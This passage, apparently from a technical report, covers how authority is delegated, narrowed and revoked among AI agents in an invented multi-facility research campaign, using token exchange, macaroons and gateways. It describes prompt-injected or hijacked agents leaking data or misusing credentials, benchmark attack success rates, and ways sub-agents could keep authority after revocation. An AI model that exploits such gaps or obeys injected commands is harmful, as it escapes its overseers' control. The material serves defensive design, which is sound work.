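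The compiler had authority from two sources, its own permission and the customer's, and couldn't indicate which it was using for which file. Hardy calls such a program a confused deputy. Checking file names didn't help, because the directory held other sensitive files and some people had good reasons to write there. The engineers then let the compiler choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two.

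Hardy's solution is a capability, a reference that both identifies a file and gives permission to use it. The customer would have to give the compiler a capability to write to the output file, and a customer who can't write to the billing file doesn't have one for that file.

An agent can make the same mistake. Suppose C lets its sub-agent write usage reports to a folder that also contains other projects' accounts. The campaign agent asks for a simulation and, because of something it has read, names one of the account files as the output file. The campaign agent couldn't write to that file itself, but the sub-agent can. Agents are more exposed than the compiler was, since the file name can come from any text they read.

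### Count only what every grant allows

The remedy is to allow an action only if every grant in the chain covers it and the facility's own policy does too. If G₁ to Gₙ are the grants and P is the policy, then:

*effective authority = G₁ ∩ G₂ ∩ … ∩ Gₙ ∩ P*

The symbol ∩ stands for intersection, meaning whatever the sets have in common. For an upper limit, such as the number of nodes, the intersection is the smallest figure. Here is the calculation for the sub-agent at C, with invented entries:

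| Source | Projects | Programs | Nodes per job | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The scientist's own account | Campaign and three others | Any | 512 | All year |
| Her grant to the campaign agent | Campaign | relax, adsorb, diffract | 64 | 1 to 30 |
| The campaign agent's grant to the sub-agent | Campaign | relax, diffract, train | 100 | 18 to 20 |
| C's policy for agents | Any project with an approved agent | relax, adsorb, diffract | 128 | Any |
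| **Effective authority** | Campaign | relax, diffract | 64 | 18 to 20 |

The campaign agent mistakenly granted the sub-agent 100 nodes, when its own limit is 64, and a program called "train" that it has no permission to run. Neither mistake gives the sub-agent extra authority. The 40-node job on day 19 goes through if it runs relax or diffract, but a 100-node job fails, even though the scientist could submit it herself.

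The rule also protects the account files, because the campaign agent's grant doesn't cover them. But the sub-agent has to write its usage reports, which nobody else in the chain may do, so it needs a separate credential for them. Requests from other agents must never cause it to use that credential.

The rule prevents some useful delegation, because people often delegate tasks they can't do themselves. B's sub-agent has no permissions at C, so it can't ask C's sub-agent for a simulation. It has to report its measurement to the campaign agent, which can request the simulation.

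The intersection limits how much each sub-agent can use, but not how much they can use together. If C's sub-agent started two helpers and gave each its full daily cap of 1,000 node-hours, both grants would be valid under the rule, but the helpers could use 2,000 node-hours a day between them. C's running total for the whole campaign prevents this.

### Trading one token for another

OAuth has a standard way to pass authority along. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *RFC 8693*, define token exchange, in which a program gives an authorisation server one token and gets back another. At C it could work like this:

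1. The campaign agent gives the sub-agent a token that represents the scientist, called the subject token.
2. The sub-agent logs in to C's authorisation server and sends the subject token, along with an actor token that identifies the sub-agent itself. It also names the service it wants to use and the scope it wants.
3. The server validates both tokens and decides whether this sub-agent may act for this scientist.
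4. The server issues a new token for C's job service.

The contents of the new token might include these fields, which the standard calls claims:

```
{
  "sub": "scientist",
  "aud": "C-job-service",
  "scope": "submit-jobs",
  "act": {
    "sub": "Agent-0420",
    "act": { "sub": "Agent-0417" }
  }
}
```

The outer "act" claim identifies the current actor, here C's sub-agent, and the inner one identifies the campaign agent that came before it. A related claim, "may_act", identifies which agent may become the actor next. If the subject token contains "may_act" with the name Agent-0420, the server can refuse to let any other agent become the actor.

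The actor token is optional in the standard. Without it, the server can only issue an impersonation token, which names only the scientist. C should therefore refuse any exchange that lacks an actor token.

None of this narrows the authority. The standard allows the new token to have a smaller scope than the old one but doesn't require it. The "may_act" claim identifies who may act next but doesn't limit what they may do. Jones and colleagues also require the receiving service to base its decision only on the token's main claims and the current actor, not on earlier actors.

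Suppose C's server checks a request against the permissions of the scientist and the sub-agent, but not those of the campaign agent. If the scientist and the sub-agent may both read controlled data, the new token will let the sub-agent read it, even though the campaign agent may use only open data. The token lists all three names correctly, and the data service accepts it. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) states that "recording a delegation chain is not the same as attenuating it", where attenuating means narrowing a grant each time someone passes it on.

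The server therefore has to calculate the intersection itself and put the result in the new token's scope. A reviewer can test this by requesting something that the scientist and the sub-agent may do but the campaign agent may not. The reviewer should also check that each token works at only one service, because a token for several services carries every requested scope at all of them.

### What an exchange at every hand-over costs

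Contacting a server at every hand-over can be fast. Uber, the ride-hailing company, does it for thousands of internal agents, and 99% of exchanges take less than 40 milliseconds, according to *Solving the Identity Crisis for AI Agents* (Mathew, Borole and Huang, 2026).

In one example, an engineer asks an agent about an alert, that agent passes the problem to a second, and the second calls a tool through a gateway. Before each call, the calling agent presents its software's SPIFFE identity document to a token service. The service checks that the agent belongs to that software, adds the agent to the chain of names, and issues a token that works at one destination and lasts a few minutes. The gateway can then apply rules to the engineer and the agents together.

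Two 40-millisecond token exchanges for each of the campaign's 1,500 jobs would add two minutes over the month, so delay is a poor reason to avoid them. However, Uber has the advantage of owning the agents, the token service and the gateway, while the campaign depends on three institutions, any of which could have an outage.

Uber's harder problem was getting every agent to use the system, because developers had built several agents before it existed. Uber now provides a standard client that makes the exchange automatically, and is still migrating older agents. Mathew and colleagues explain how the system restricts each token to one destination, but give no rule for narrowing the permitted actions from one agent to the next.

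### Macaroons

An agent can also narrow a grant without contacting a server. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) introduces a credential for this that works somewhat like a web cookie. It relies on HMAC, a function that turns a secret key and a message into a short code. Nobody can produce the code without the key, or work out the key from the code.

A macaroon starts with an identifier, *id*, and a root key, *K*, that only the issuing service knows. Each restriction, called a caveat, gets a signature whose key is the previous signature:

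*sig₀ = HMAC(K, id)*

*sigᵢ = HMAC(sigᵢ₋₁, cᵢ)*

Here *cᵢ* is the *i*th caveat. The macaroon contains the identifier, all the caveats in plain text and only the last signature. C could issue one to the campaign agent with two caveats, and the campaign agent could add a third for the sub-agent:

```
C:               sig1 = HMAC(sig0, "project = campaign")
C:               sig2 = HMAC(sig1, "nodes <= 64")
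Campaign agent:  sig3 = HMAC(sig2, "program = relax or diffract")
```

The campaign agent has sig2, so it can calculate sig3 by itself. It then gives the sub-agent the three caveats and sig3, and keeps sig2.

To remove the third caveat, the sub-agent would need sig2, which it can't compute from sig3 because HMAC is one-way. If it changes "64" to "640", C will detect the change when it recalculates the whole chain from *K* and gets a different result. The sub-agent can add a new caveat, "nodes <= 640", but the old one still applies because every caveat must hold.

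The protection fails if the sub-agent can get the campaign agent's own macaroon, which grants wider authority. Both agents may run on the same university cloud account, so the sub-agent must not be able to read the campaign agent's files.

Caveats can also require evidence from someone else. For example, B could issue a macaroon that works only with a fresh statement from its safety office that the experiment's documents are in place. Birgisson and colleagues consider these third-party caveats their main innovation.

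Macaroons have two weaknesses. Anyone who steals one can use it, unless a caveat requires further proof, such as a signature made with a particular private key. Also, only a service that knows *K* can check a macaroon. If C gave *K* to the university, the university could also forge macaroons, so each facility in the campaign would have to issue its own.

### Online exchange against offline narrowing

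| | Token exchange | Macaroons |
|---|---|---|
| Delay at each hand-over | One request to a server | A calculation on the agent's own machine |
| Withdrawing authority | The server can refuse the next exchange | The issuer must check at the time of use, or the macaroon must expire soon |
| Who has to narrow the grant correctly | The authorisation server | Every agent that passes it on |
| If the server is down | No new hand-overs | Hand-overs continue |

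*CAPMAS* (Veski, Guerraoui and Froelicher, 2026) compared the two directly. On an ordinary computer, adding a restriction to a macaroon took about 0.01 milliseconds, while an exchange took 0.30. Macaroons also halved the delay from delegation and needed as little as a third of the bandwidth. These savings would hardly matter in practice, because a request to a complete system with several agents took 10.8 seconds on average, of which the language model accounted for about 10.

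CAPMAS also shows that offline narrowing doesn't remove the need for a server. Agents narrow their macaroons locally, but each service still sends every request to the central identity system for checking. This lets an administrator cancel a request's authority at once. During an outage, however, agents can still hand over work but can't use the authority they receive.

The more important difference is how far each agent must be trusted. With ordinary macaroons, an agent that forgets to add a restriction passes on everything it has. CAPMAS requires each agent to add its name and a list of the permissions it is passing on, and the identity system rejects the request if either is missing. Otherwise, the system applies the intersection rule, allowing only what appears on every list and in every agent's own permissions.

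This protects against mistakes better than against malice. Veski and colleagues assume that a model may misbehave but that the code around it can be trusted. A malicious agent could enter the name of a more privileged agent. They suggest having a separate proxy add the names, or having each agent sign its own step, though signing is slower.

Token exchange is the better default for the campaign because C's staff can make one server calculate the limits correctly but can't inspect every agent that might pass on a macaroon. Macaroons make sense at a facility like A, which has no authorisation server, since issuing and checking them takes little more than a secret key and a short program.

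### Who signs the first grant

In token exchange, the facility's server issues the statement that an agent may act for the scientist. South and colleagues propose that the scientist sign this statement herself. Their design uses her ordinary login token, a second token that describes the agent, and a delegation token that refers to both. The delegation token states the agent's limits, when the token expires, and where a service can check whether the scientist has revoked it.

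This suits work across institutions because any facility that trusts the university's login service can verify the token. A, B and C could all see the same signed grant, and altering it would invalidate the signature. But the campaign agent can't sign for the scientist. She would have to sign a token for each sub-agent before day 1, or be available whenever the campaign agent needed a new one.

She also has to know what she is signing. South and colleagues suggest that she describe the permissions in ordinary language, have a language model turn them into formal rules, and then correct and approve the rules. They consider ordinary language too ambiguous to serve as the limit itself. They would base the rules on resources, such as folders and services, because software can list those more easily than every task. They leave the reliability of the model's translation to future work.

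### Bounded Agents

Muruaga's design, from August 2026, is the most complete attempt to enforce the intersection at each hand-over. A gateway outside the language model keeps the chain of principals, their limits and a history of what they have done. An agent's scope has four parts: resources (R), types of action (A), classes of data (D) and forbidden combinations of actions (X). When one agent delegates to another, the gateway combines the first agent's scope with the limits of the second agent's role:

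*S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)*

The first three parts can only shrink, while the list of forbidden combinations can only grow, because the union (∪) includes everything on either list. If the scientist forbids reading unpublished data and then sending an external message, no agent further down can drop that rule. The scheme allows exceptions to forbidden pairs only if whoever starts the session declares them in advance.

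Budgets also pass down the chain, including limits on delegation depth, irreversible actions and computing cost. A sub-agent can't have a higher ceiling than its parent, and what its parent has already used counts against its budget. Muruaga proves from this that the resources an agent can reach never increase at a hand-over.

The gateway makes six checks before each action:

- The agent has a verified identity in the chain.
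- The action is within its scope and budget, and doesn't complete a forbidden combination.
- The request belongs to this task and this version of the policy.
- A high-impact action has a valid approval.
- The log is available to record it.
- The action fits the purpose that the user declared at the start.

Muruaga tested the gateway on 99 chains of two to eight hand-overs, and it made the expected decision on every one, allowing 23 and refusing 76. A tougher test used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office, banking, travel and messaging tasks while an attacker tries to misdirect them. Muruaga inserted the attacker's command directly, as if the model had already been misdirected. Without the gateway, 75% to 100% of attempts to leak data succeeded, depending on the kind of task, and with it none did. The success rate fell from 38.6% to 4.0% for destructive attacks and from 90.5% to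 12.1% for attacks that manipulated records or settings.

The checks took at most 0.24 milliseconds in 99% of cases, not counting network delays. They also blocked some legitimate work, so the agents completed 8.6 percentage points fewer of their proper tasks when a simulated person could approve risky actions, and 13.9 points fewer when nobody could.

The results depend heavily on the list of forbidden combinations. In a second benchmark, InjecAgent, the gateway stopped all 544 attempts to steal data. When Muruaga removed one pair from the list, 39.9% of those attempts succeeded. Even with the full list, 60.4% of attacks that needed only one permitted action succeeded.

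The gateway checks only the type of action and the resource, so it treats running a furnace at 800 °C the same as running it at 1,200 °C. The facility has to catch the difference with its own limits on each request. The gateway's history also covers only one session, and Muruaga acknowledges that an attacker can read data in one session and send them out in the next. Agents in a 30-day campaign will probably be restarted many times, so the history would have to survive each restart.

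The benchmarks are synthetic, and Muruaga designed the chain tests and the more adaptive attacks. The evidence justifies copying the scope calculation, but a facility should run its own tests before relying on the gateway.

### Failures without an attacker

Much of this work addresses the risk of hijacked agents. Tallam (2026) argues in *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* that the problem would remain even if nobody could trick an agent. Each agent in a chain may have permission for its own step while the workflow as a whole does something nobody authorised.

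Tallam reports three faults from a commercial AI platform, none of which involved an attack. In one, a gateway was supposed to restrict each user's session to a particular workspace. When it failed to set the restriction, it silently continued with the user's general access. In another, the platform reported that a user had entered a restricted workspace when the restriction had never taken effect. In the third, add-on components could present valid credentials although nobody had verified the software inside them. The engineers fixed the first two by making the request fail whenever the restriction did not take effect.

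Three cases from one platform don't show how common such faults are. But they are easy to imagine at a facility, where a developer may well prefer continuing with slightly too much access to stopping an experiment. The intersection rule gives no protection if the software ignores a grant it can't read, so the software has to treat a missing or unreadable grant as no permission.

Tallam also describes a problem that narrowing authority can't solve. An agent may have permission to read two sets of data that together reveal something neither reveals alone. In the campaign, A's recipes and B's measurements might together expose an industrial partner's unpublished material. Tallam offers no general solution, but wants systems to restrict which sources an agent may combine and record which sources went into each result. Limiting the campaign to open data reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

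An incomplete answer can also mislead. In Tallam's example, an analyst asks for a summary of a company's liabilities, but the agent that gathers the documents can't open one restricted memo. Refusing access to the memo is correct, but the summary may look complete without it. A sub-agent should therefore report both its results and what it couldn't read.

### Two hand-overs in the invented campaign

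At A, the queue software issues the campaign agent a macaroon for the 8 registered recipes. One caveat requires a signature from the sub-agent's private key, so a stolen copy is useless without that key. A can already check this signature. Each morning the campaign agent adds caveats that limit the macaroon to the day's recipes and passes the restricted version to the sub-agent. On day 21 the sub-agent misreads its instructions and requests a recipe from the previous day's list. The recipe is one of the 8, but A refuses the request because that morning's caveats don't allow it.

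C uses token exchange. On day 22 its authorisation server restarts and can't load the campaign agent's grant. The server still recognises the scientist and the sub-agent, and the scientist's own account would allow 512 nodes and four projects. The server issues no token because C has configured it to treat a missing grant as a refusal. The sub-agent reports the error to the campaign agent and waits. C's staff restore the grant 40 minutes later, and the delay holds up one or two jobs.

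## Keep authority valid for weeks and able to be withdrawn

C's server fault on day 22 delayed the campaign by 40 minutes. Queues cause much longer delays. Suppose C's sub-agent submits a job on day 5 and the job waits three days to start. If the job carries a one-hour access token, the token will have expired 71 hours before the job starts, and the job can't fetch its input files. If it carries a token that lasts the whole campaign, the job will run, but anyone who copies the token on day 5 can use it for another 25 days.

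The usual answer is to separate the grant from the credential, because no single lifetime solves both problems. The grant lasts for weeks but stays on a server, where staff can cancel it. The credentials issued under it last minutes or hours. A queued job needs only a reference to the grant. When the job's turn comes, C's scheduler checks that the grant is still active and gets the job a new credential.

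### How Academy renews an agent's access

Academy, the software that ran the search for carbon-capture materials, uses this separation for agents that work at different sites. The agents communicate through a central service called the exchange, where each has a mailbox. Kamatar and colleagues describe these steps:

1. The program that launches an agent registers it with Globus Auth, which gives the agent its own application identity.
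2. The launcher creates a mailbox on the exchange and links it to that identity.
3. The launcher obtains a delegated token for the agent and starts the agent with it.
4. The agent trades the delegated token for a refresh token, which it uses to obtain access tokens.
5. When the agent presents an access token, the exchange checks with Globus Auth that the token is valid and belongs to the owner of the mailbox. It stores the answer for 60 seconds.

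The user can cut the agent off by revoking the delegated token on Globus's website or with its Python software. This also invalidates the refresh token and any access tokens issued from it. The exchange detects the revocation when its cached result for the token expires.

Permission on the exchange is all or nothing, so staff can't let a suspect agent report its status while stopping it from requesting work. Kamatar and colleagues plan finer controls. The design also assumes that the launcher can be trusted. If the campaign agent launched its own sub-agents, a prompt injection could compromise the launcher, so the university should use a fixed program to launch all three.

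Revocation also stops only the agent's messages, so the agent's process and any jobs it has already submitted can keep running. The benchmarks ran up to 3,328 agents at once and measured speed and memory, but they didn't time a revocation.

### A new grant for each work cycle

A refresh token keeps renewing access without anyone checking whether the agent should still have it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls the result authorisation decay. A token may stay valid after its task ends, and a call that was fine as the first step may be wrong as the fiftieth. But asking a person to renew access too often leads to fatigue and to broad "remember my approval" settings.

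AgentBound, a framework from June 2026, makes renewal a fresh decision by software. Kaul, Lan and Gupta (2026), in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents*, divide authority into two levels:

- A standing delegation, which the owner signs, names the agent, its maximum scope, its schedule and a final expiry date. The agent can't use it to do anything directly.
- A task delegation covers one work cycle. The system creates it from the standing delegation, with a narrower scope and a short lifetime.

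Before each cycle, the system fetches the owner's current rules and puts a hash of them in the task delegation. In the campaign, the scientist would sign once for 30 days, and C's sub-agent would get a new grant each morning. If she banned one of the three programs on day 10, the grant for day 11 would include the ban without further action from her or the agent.

A grant that is renewed daily and that no service rechecks could remain usable for almost a day after revocation. Hourly renewal would shorten that delay but require 720 renewals over 30 days at each site where the agent works continuously. Kaul and colleagues want task delegations to be short-lived but give no figure. The service that creates the grants is also an attractive target. AgentBound assumes that it is never compromised, but an attacker who controlled it could keep issuing grants until day 30.

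Nobody has yet shown how well AgentBound works. Kaul and colleagues define a benchmark for it but leave the results to a future release. The two-level grant is still worth copying because it is simple and a facility can build it from ordinary tokens.

### Authority that depends on current evidence

A problem that arises between scheduled renewals can go unnoticed. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes making an agent's authority depend on evidence that it can do the work safely, and reducing that authority when the evidence no longer applies.

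The proposal, from November 2026, distinguishes valid evidence from applicable evidence. Suppose A tested the agent's recipes on a calibrated furnace before day 1. When the furnace drifts on day 12, the test report is still genuine and the agent hasn't changed, but the report no longer describes the conditions at A. The system would respond like this:

1. A monitor reports the drift.
2. The system looks up which evidence assumed a calibrated furnace.
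3. It works out which claims about the agent still have enough support.
4. A policy turns those claims into new limits, which can never exceed the ceiling that the scientist set.
5. If the limits have changed, the system raises the agent's authority epoch, which is a version number.

Each approved action carries the epoch in which the system approved it. Shajari gives the example of a share order approved in epoch 41. While the order waits in a queue, the agent's trading limit falls and the epoch becomes 42. A check just before execution finds the old epoch and rejects the order. The same check would work for a job that waits three days at C.

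Shajari tested a prototype on share trading with a simulated broker. When the market moved outside the conditions in which the agent had been evaluated, its maximum order fell from $10,000 to $1,000 and it lost permission to trade live. It regained its authority when the market returned to those conditions. Changing the dashboard's colour theme had no effect, as intended. Under a more tolerant policy, the same evidence still allowed the agent to trade live, with a $5,000 limit, so A and C could reasonably respond differently to the same fault.

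The prototype also stopped an order with an old epoch before it reached the broker. However, that order went directly to the gateway. The test did not cover an order waiting in a queue, which is the case that matters most at C. The system can respond only to listed dependencies, and a real furnace may fail in a way that nobody thought of.

The prototype keeps one epoch for all of an agent's limits. In the campaign, lowering the temperature limit at A would invalidate every approval at C, even those for unrelated jobs. A separate epoch for each facility would avoid this.

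### Telling the other facilities

A's staff can suspend the agent at A immediately, but B and C also need to know. The standard *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (CAEP; Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines events that one organisation can send to another, for example when it ends a session, revokes a credential or raises its estimate of a user's risk from low to high. It covers "human or robotic users".

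For the campaign, the university could send B and C a "session revoked" event that names Agent-0417. The event can include an explanation for administrators and the times of both the revocation and the message, so C can measure how late the news was. C still decides how to respond. That suits facilities that set their own rules, but sending the event doesn't guarantee that anything stops.

CAEP has no specific event for a replaced model or a hijacked agent. The university would have to report either as a change in risk level and explain it in the reason field, and the facilities would have to agree beforehand on what that explanation means.

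Delivery also takes time. Under *CAEP Interoperability Profile 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Deshpande and Schreiber, 2026), the sender either pushes events to the receiver or waits for the receiver to request them. If C requests them every five minutes, an event can be almost five minutes old when it arrives. C can also request a test event, and should do so regularly, because otherwise it can't tell a broken connection from a period without events.

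The OpenID Foundation (2025) approved CAEP as a final specification in September 2025. A year later, the draft for making different companies' products work together was still under review, according to the OpenID Foundation's *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification* (2026). A presentation at FOSDEM, an open-source software conference, lists adopters such as Cisco, Google and IBM, none of which is a research facility. Olivier writes that the working group is extending the standard towards agents. For now, a campaign should plan to use a phone call and, at each facility, a script that cancels everything under one identifier.

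*Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026), still a draft, proposes a single request for an authorisation server to revoke all of a user's tokens and make the user log in again. This would help if somebody stole the scientist's own login, but it would be the wrong choice for the furnace fault because it would also cut off her three other projects.

### The worst delay after revocation

Suppose the university revokes the campaign's access at noon. If a service checked the agent's token just before noon and stores the answer for 60 seconds, as Academy's exchange does, it will accept the token until almost 12:01. If the agent has a self-contained one-hour token, issued just before noon, and no service rechecks it, the token will work until almost 1:00. For an agent in constant use, the average delays are half as long, at 30 seconds and 30 minutes.

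A hijacked sub-agent at C could submit its whole daily allowance of 1,000 node-hours in an hour, or 2,000 if that hour included midnight, when the allowance resets. A lower hourly cap would limit the damage even if the revocation arrived late.

Delays add up when one cache feeds another. If the login service stores an answer for 60 seconds and a gateway then stores it for another 60, the gateway's answer can be two minutes out of date. Caches at separate facilities don't make the delay longer, because they all expire at about the same time.

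Sub-agents can extend the delay much further. *ResidualAuth* (2026) points out that OAuth's token exchange standard doesn't require a lasting link between the old token and the new one. Suppose the campaign agent's one-hour token is still in use just before one o'clock, and the sub-agent exchanges it at a server that doesn't check for revocation. The sub-agent then gets another hour. If every token lasts *L* and agents make *n* such exchanges in a row, then:

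*worst delay = (n + 1) × L*

C can prevent this by never letting a new token outlast the old one, which brings the worst case back to one hour. It should also check at every exchange whether the original grant is still active.

An unlinked refresh token is worse. If C's sub-agent has one and the university revokes only the campaign agent's grant on day 12, the sub-agent could keep working until day 30. ResidualAuth contrasts this with Vault, a product for managing credentials, where revoking a parent token normally revokes its child tokens too. But Vault allows "orphan" tokens that have no parent, so a designer has to make sure sub-agents never receive one.

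When a site is offline, the delay before a withdrawal takes effect depends on the site's settings. Suppose A loses its connection while the sub-agent is running on a computer inside the laboratory. If A refuses new requests once its 60-second cache expires, the sub-agent stops within a minute. If A keeps using the last answer it received, the sub-agent can continue for the whole outage. One-hour tokens limit the delay only if the server that renews them is outside A, because a server inside A would not receive the withdrawal and would keep renewing them.

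| Situation | Worst delay |
|---|---|
| Service rechecks the token, with a 60-second cache | 1 minute |
| One-hour token that no service rechecks | 1 hour |
| Sub-agent exchanges that token, with no link and no check | 2 hours |
| Sub-agent has an unlinked refresh token, revocation on day 12 | 18 days |
| Site offline, refuses requests once its cache expires | 1 minute |
| Site offline, relies on the last answer | The whole outage |

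These delays run from when somebody revokes the access to when the service refuses new requests. They don't include the time it takes to notice the problem and deliver the message, and work that the service has already accepted can continue for longer.

### Work that survives revocation

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, describe how an agent's work can continue after the agent appears to have been shut down. An operator cancels a task, gets a confirmation, revokes the token and sees the agent's process end. But the agent had already sent a message to a queue elsewhere, and another machine can still act on it. Timers, automatic retries and reservations can cause the same problem.

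They recommend retiring the grant first, so nobody can issue new authority under it. Each service that carries out actions then sets up a fence, a check that rejects anything still relying on the retired grant. Finally, each service accounts for whatever it accepted before its fence was in place. If a service can't do this, the result is "indeterminate", however long the operator waits. So while A is offline, the scientist shouldn't assume work there has stopped.

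In a small test, a late action went through in both runs that relied on cancellation alone and the one run that retired the grant without a fence. The fence blocked the same action in both runs that used it, and it still worked after a restart. All 17 test cases ended as expected, but they ran locally, with harmless records in place of real actions and no outside services. They support the logic of the fence but don't show that a real scheduler or robot would apply it correctly.

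At C, the fence fits most naturally in the scheduler. The scheduler should check the grant and start the job in one indivisible step because, as Shajari notes, even a check made immediately before an action leaves a gap in which the authority can change.

Revocation can also stop work that is still authorized. For example, C might run a file-transfer agent that serves the campaign and several other projects. Zhou and Zhang's VERA system removes a single link between agents and lets a shared agent keep its access as long as another valid grant supports it. Zhu and Wang add that any unfinished work must move explicitly to the other grant. Otherwise the file-transfer agent could keep doing the campaign's work after the campaign has lost its authority.

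### Stopping jobs and syntheses safely

The right way to stop an agent depends on why its authority ended. After an equipment fault, its earlier requests are probably legitimate and worth saving, but after a hijacking, any of them could be part of the attack.

| Work | Fault or temporary suspension | Suspected hijacking or theft |
|---|---|---|
| Queued job | Hold it and check it again if the grant returns | Cancel it and keep a copy of its script |
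| Running job | Let it finish, or save its state and stop | Stop it at once and isolate its output |
| Half-finished synthesis | Finish the recipe if the equipment is safe, otherwise stop at the next safe point | Abandon the recipe and bring the equipment to a safe state |

When the campaign ends normally on day 30, C cancels the queued jobs and lets the running ones finish.

A running job may need to save its results after its token has stopped working. C can use its own authority to let the job write to a holding folder, where staff can inspect the files before anyone uses them. Automatic restarts, like those in the carbon-capture search, would undo the stop, so C should treat a restart as a new job and check the grant again.

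A synthesis is different because the chemistry continues after the commands stop. If the robot froze, it could leave a furnace at 800 °C or a reactive mixture in an open container. Zhu and Wang's guarantee doesn't cover physical processes, so A has to provide one that does. Revocation should remove the agent's right to give new instructions, while A's controller carries out a stopping sequence that A's chemists wrote in advance for each recipe. The sequence must work without the agent, its token or a network connection.

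For one of the campaign's recipes, the sequence might depend on the stage. Before heating, the robot closes the containers and puts them aside. During heating, the controller lowers the temperature at a rate that won't crack the furnace lining. During cooling, it continues the cooling. In each case the robot labels the sample incomplete so that B doesn't measure it as a normal one. Staff can still use the emergency stop if the sequence goes wrong.

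On day 12 of the invented campaign, A's staff discover the furnace drift at 2:00 p.m. and suspend the sub-agent. One sample is at 700 °C, and the controller cools it over four hours. Five syntheses haven't started, so A returns them to the budget. A's manager phones the university, which suspends the campaign's grant at 2:10 and notifies B and C. C checks for new events every five minutes, so its fence is in place by 2:15. C holds nine queued jobs and lets two running ones finish.

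B has a shift booked for day 13. The evidence for samples from before the drift still applies, so the university issues a narrower grant that lets B's sub-agent measure only those samples. A recalibrates the furnace that afternoon, and the university restores the full grant under a new version number. C then checks its nine held jobs against the new version, releases seven, and cancels the two based on samples from the faulty furnace.

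## Choose which actions need a person or an independent check

After A repaired its furnace on day 12, C's software released seven held jobs and cancelled two without asking anyone. If a person had to approve every synthesis and every job instead, the 400 syntheses and 1,500 jobs would produce 1,900 requests over 30 days, or about 63 a day, not counting exposures at B. At two minutes each, they would take the approver more than two hours a day, including weekends. A request would arrive about every 23 minutes, day and night. If she answered only between nine and five, two-thirds of the requests would arrive while she was away and wait eight hours on average.

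### Sort actions by what could go wrong

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a simple rule for when an agent should stop and ask. If *p* is the estimated chance of success, *τ* the lowest acceptable chance and *B* the most the agent may spend on its own, then:

*ask a person if p < τ, or the action is irreversible, or its cost exceeds B*

This rule would require approval too often in the campaign. The robot can't turn a finished sample back into its ingredients, so every synthesis is irreversible and a person would have to approve all 400, including those that risk only two grams of cheap powder. The estimate *p* is also unreliable if it comes from the agent, because a hijacked agent can report any number. It is therefore reasonable to require an extra approval when *p* is low, but a high *p* should never be used to waive one.

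*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) sorts actions by impact as well as reversibility. Rules that always refuse come first, then rules that always allow, and a person decides the rest. A facility can extend this with a class of actions that a program checks:

1. Remove anything the agent may never do, such as deleting raw data.
2. For each remaining action, write down the worst result that the permission limits still allow. Describe the consequence and not only the command. As *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out, cancelling a tool call does not remove data that it has already copied.
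3. Decide whether somebody could undo that result, compensate for it or pause the action halfway.
4. Estimate the cost of one mistake, and of as many as the agent could make before anyone noticed.
5. If the action changes nothing, or only something that is cheap to put back, let it run with the ordinary permission check.
6. If software can tell a safe request from a dangerous one by its numbers and the state of the equipment, have a program check each request.
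7. Send everything else to a person, along with anything that could injure someone.

Here is the result for some of the campaign's actions, with invented entries:

| Action | Worst result within the limits | Can anyone undo it? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search a catalogue or check a job's status | Slower service for others | Nothing to undo | Runs freely |
| Cancel one of the campaign's queued jobs | A lost place in the queue | Mostly, by resubmitting | Runs freely |
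| Job of up to 80 node-hours | 80 wasted node-hours | The output, but not the node-hours | Program |
| Job of more than 80 node-hours | 100 wasted node-hours | The output, but not the node-hours | The scientist |
| Synthesis at up to 800 °C | 2 g of wasted material | No, but it is cheap to repeat | Program |
| Synthesis above 800 °C | A cracked furnace lining | No, and repairs take weeks | A's chemist |
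| Exposure during a shift | A spoiled sample | No, but A can make another | Program |
| Start of a shift at B | A ruined detector or an injury | No | B's floor coordinator |

### What a batch approval gives up

One approval can also cover many actions. The figures below use the daily caps from the campaign's permission table:

| Approval at A and C | Requests in 30 days | The most that one approval allows |
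|---|---|---|
| Every action | 1,900 | 1 synthesis or 1 job |
| Once a day | 60 | 20 syntheses, or 75 jobs using 1,000 node-hours |
| Once a week | 10 | 140 syntheses, or 525 jobs using 7,000 node-hours |
| Once for the campaign | 2 | 400 syntheses, or 1,500 jobs using 20,000 node-hours |

A batch can be a list of actions or a set of limits. If A's chemist approves a list of tomorrow's 13 syntheses, she can check each one, but the agent can't respond to a surprising result until the next list. If she approves limits, the agent can respond at once, but she is agreeing to experiments that nobody has chosen yet. Either approval can go out of date. For example, limits she approved on the morning of day 12 would have allowed more syntheses in the drifting furnace. A hijacked agent could also use whatever approval remained.

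South prefers setting limits on agents and asking a person when something unusual comes up. His example is an advertising agent that turns one instruction into hundreds of changes within seconds, too many for anyone to approve individually.

The campaign can work the same way. Each facility approves its limits once, before day 1. If the agent later needs approval for 25 hot syntheses, 15 large jobs and the six shifts at B, the total is 49 approvals in 30 days, including the initial ones. That is fewer than two a day, and programs check the other 1,860 syntheses and jobs.

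### PegasusAI Studio's three levels

Thareja and colleagues describe an agent's freedom on three levels:

- At *assist*, the agent answers questions and proposes changes, and the user makes them.
- At *approve*, the agent makes changes and runs commands itself, but needs the user's confirmation for the riskier ones.
- At *autopilot*, it acts without asking.

Studio's default is *approve*. The agent can read logs and look up documentation freely, so it can diagnose a failure while the user is away. Submitting a workflow, including resubmitting one after a repair, always counts as risky, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands, because Thareja and colleagues don't yet have evidence that agents can do it reliably without correction.

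Studio has started collecting such evidence. After a workflow fails, the software records whether the user asked the agent for help, whether she ran the workflow again and how that run ended. It then prompts her to say whether the agent's suggestion fixed the problem. In November 2026 the team had no answers to report.

When a facility decides whether a type of action still needs approval, checking the results of past actions is better than counting approvals, because an approver who has stopped reading the requests would produce the same record of 200 acceptances in a row as a careful one.

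### A laboratory agent that can only propose

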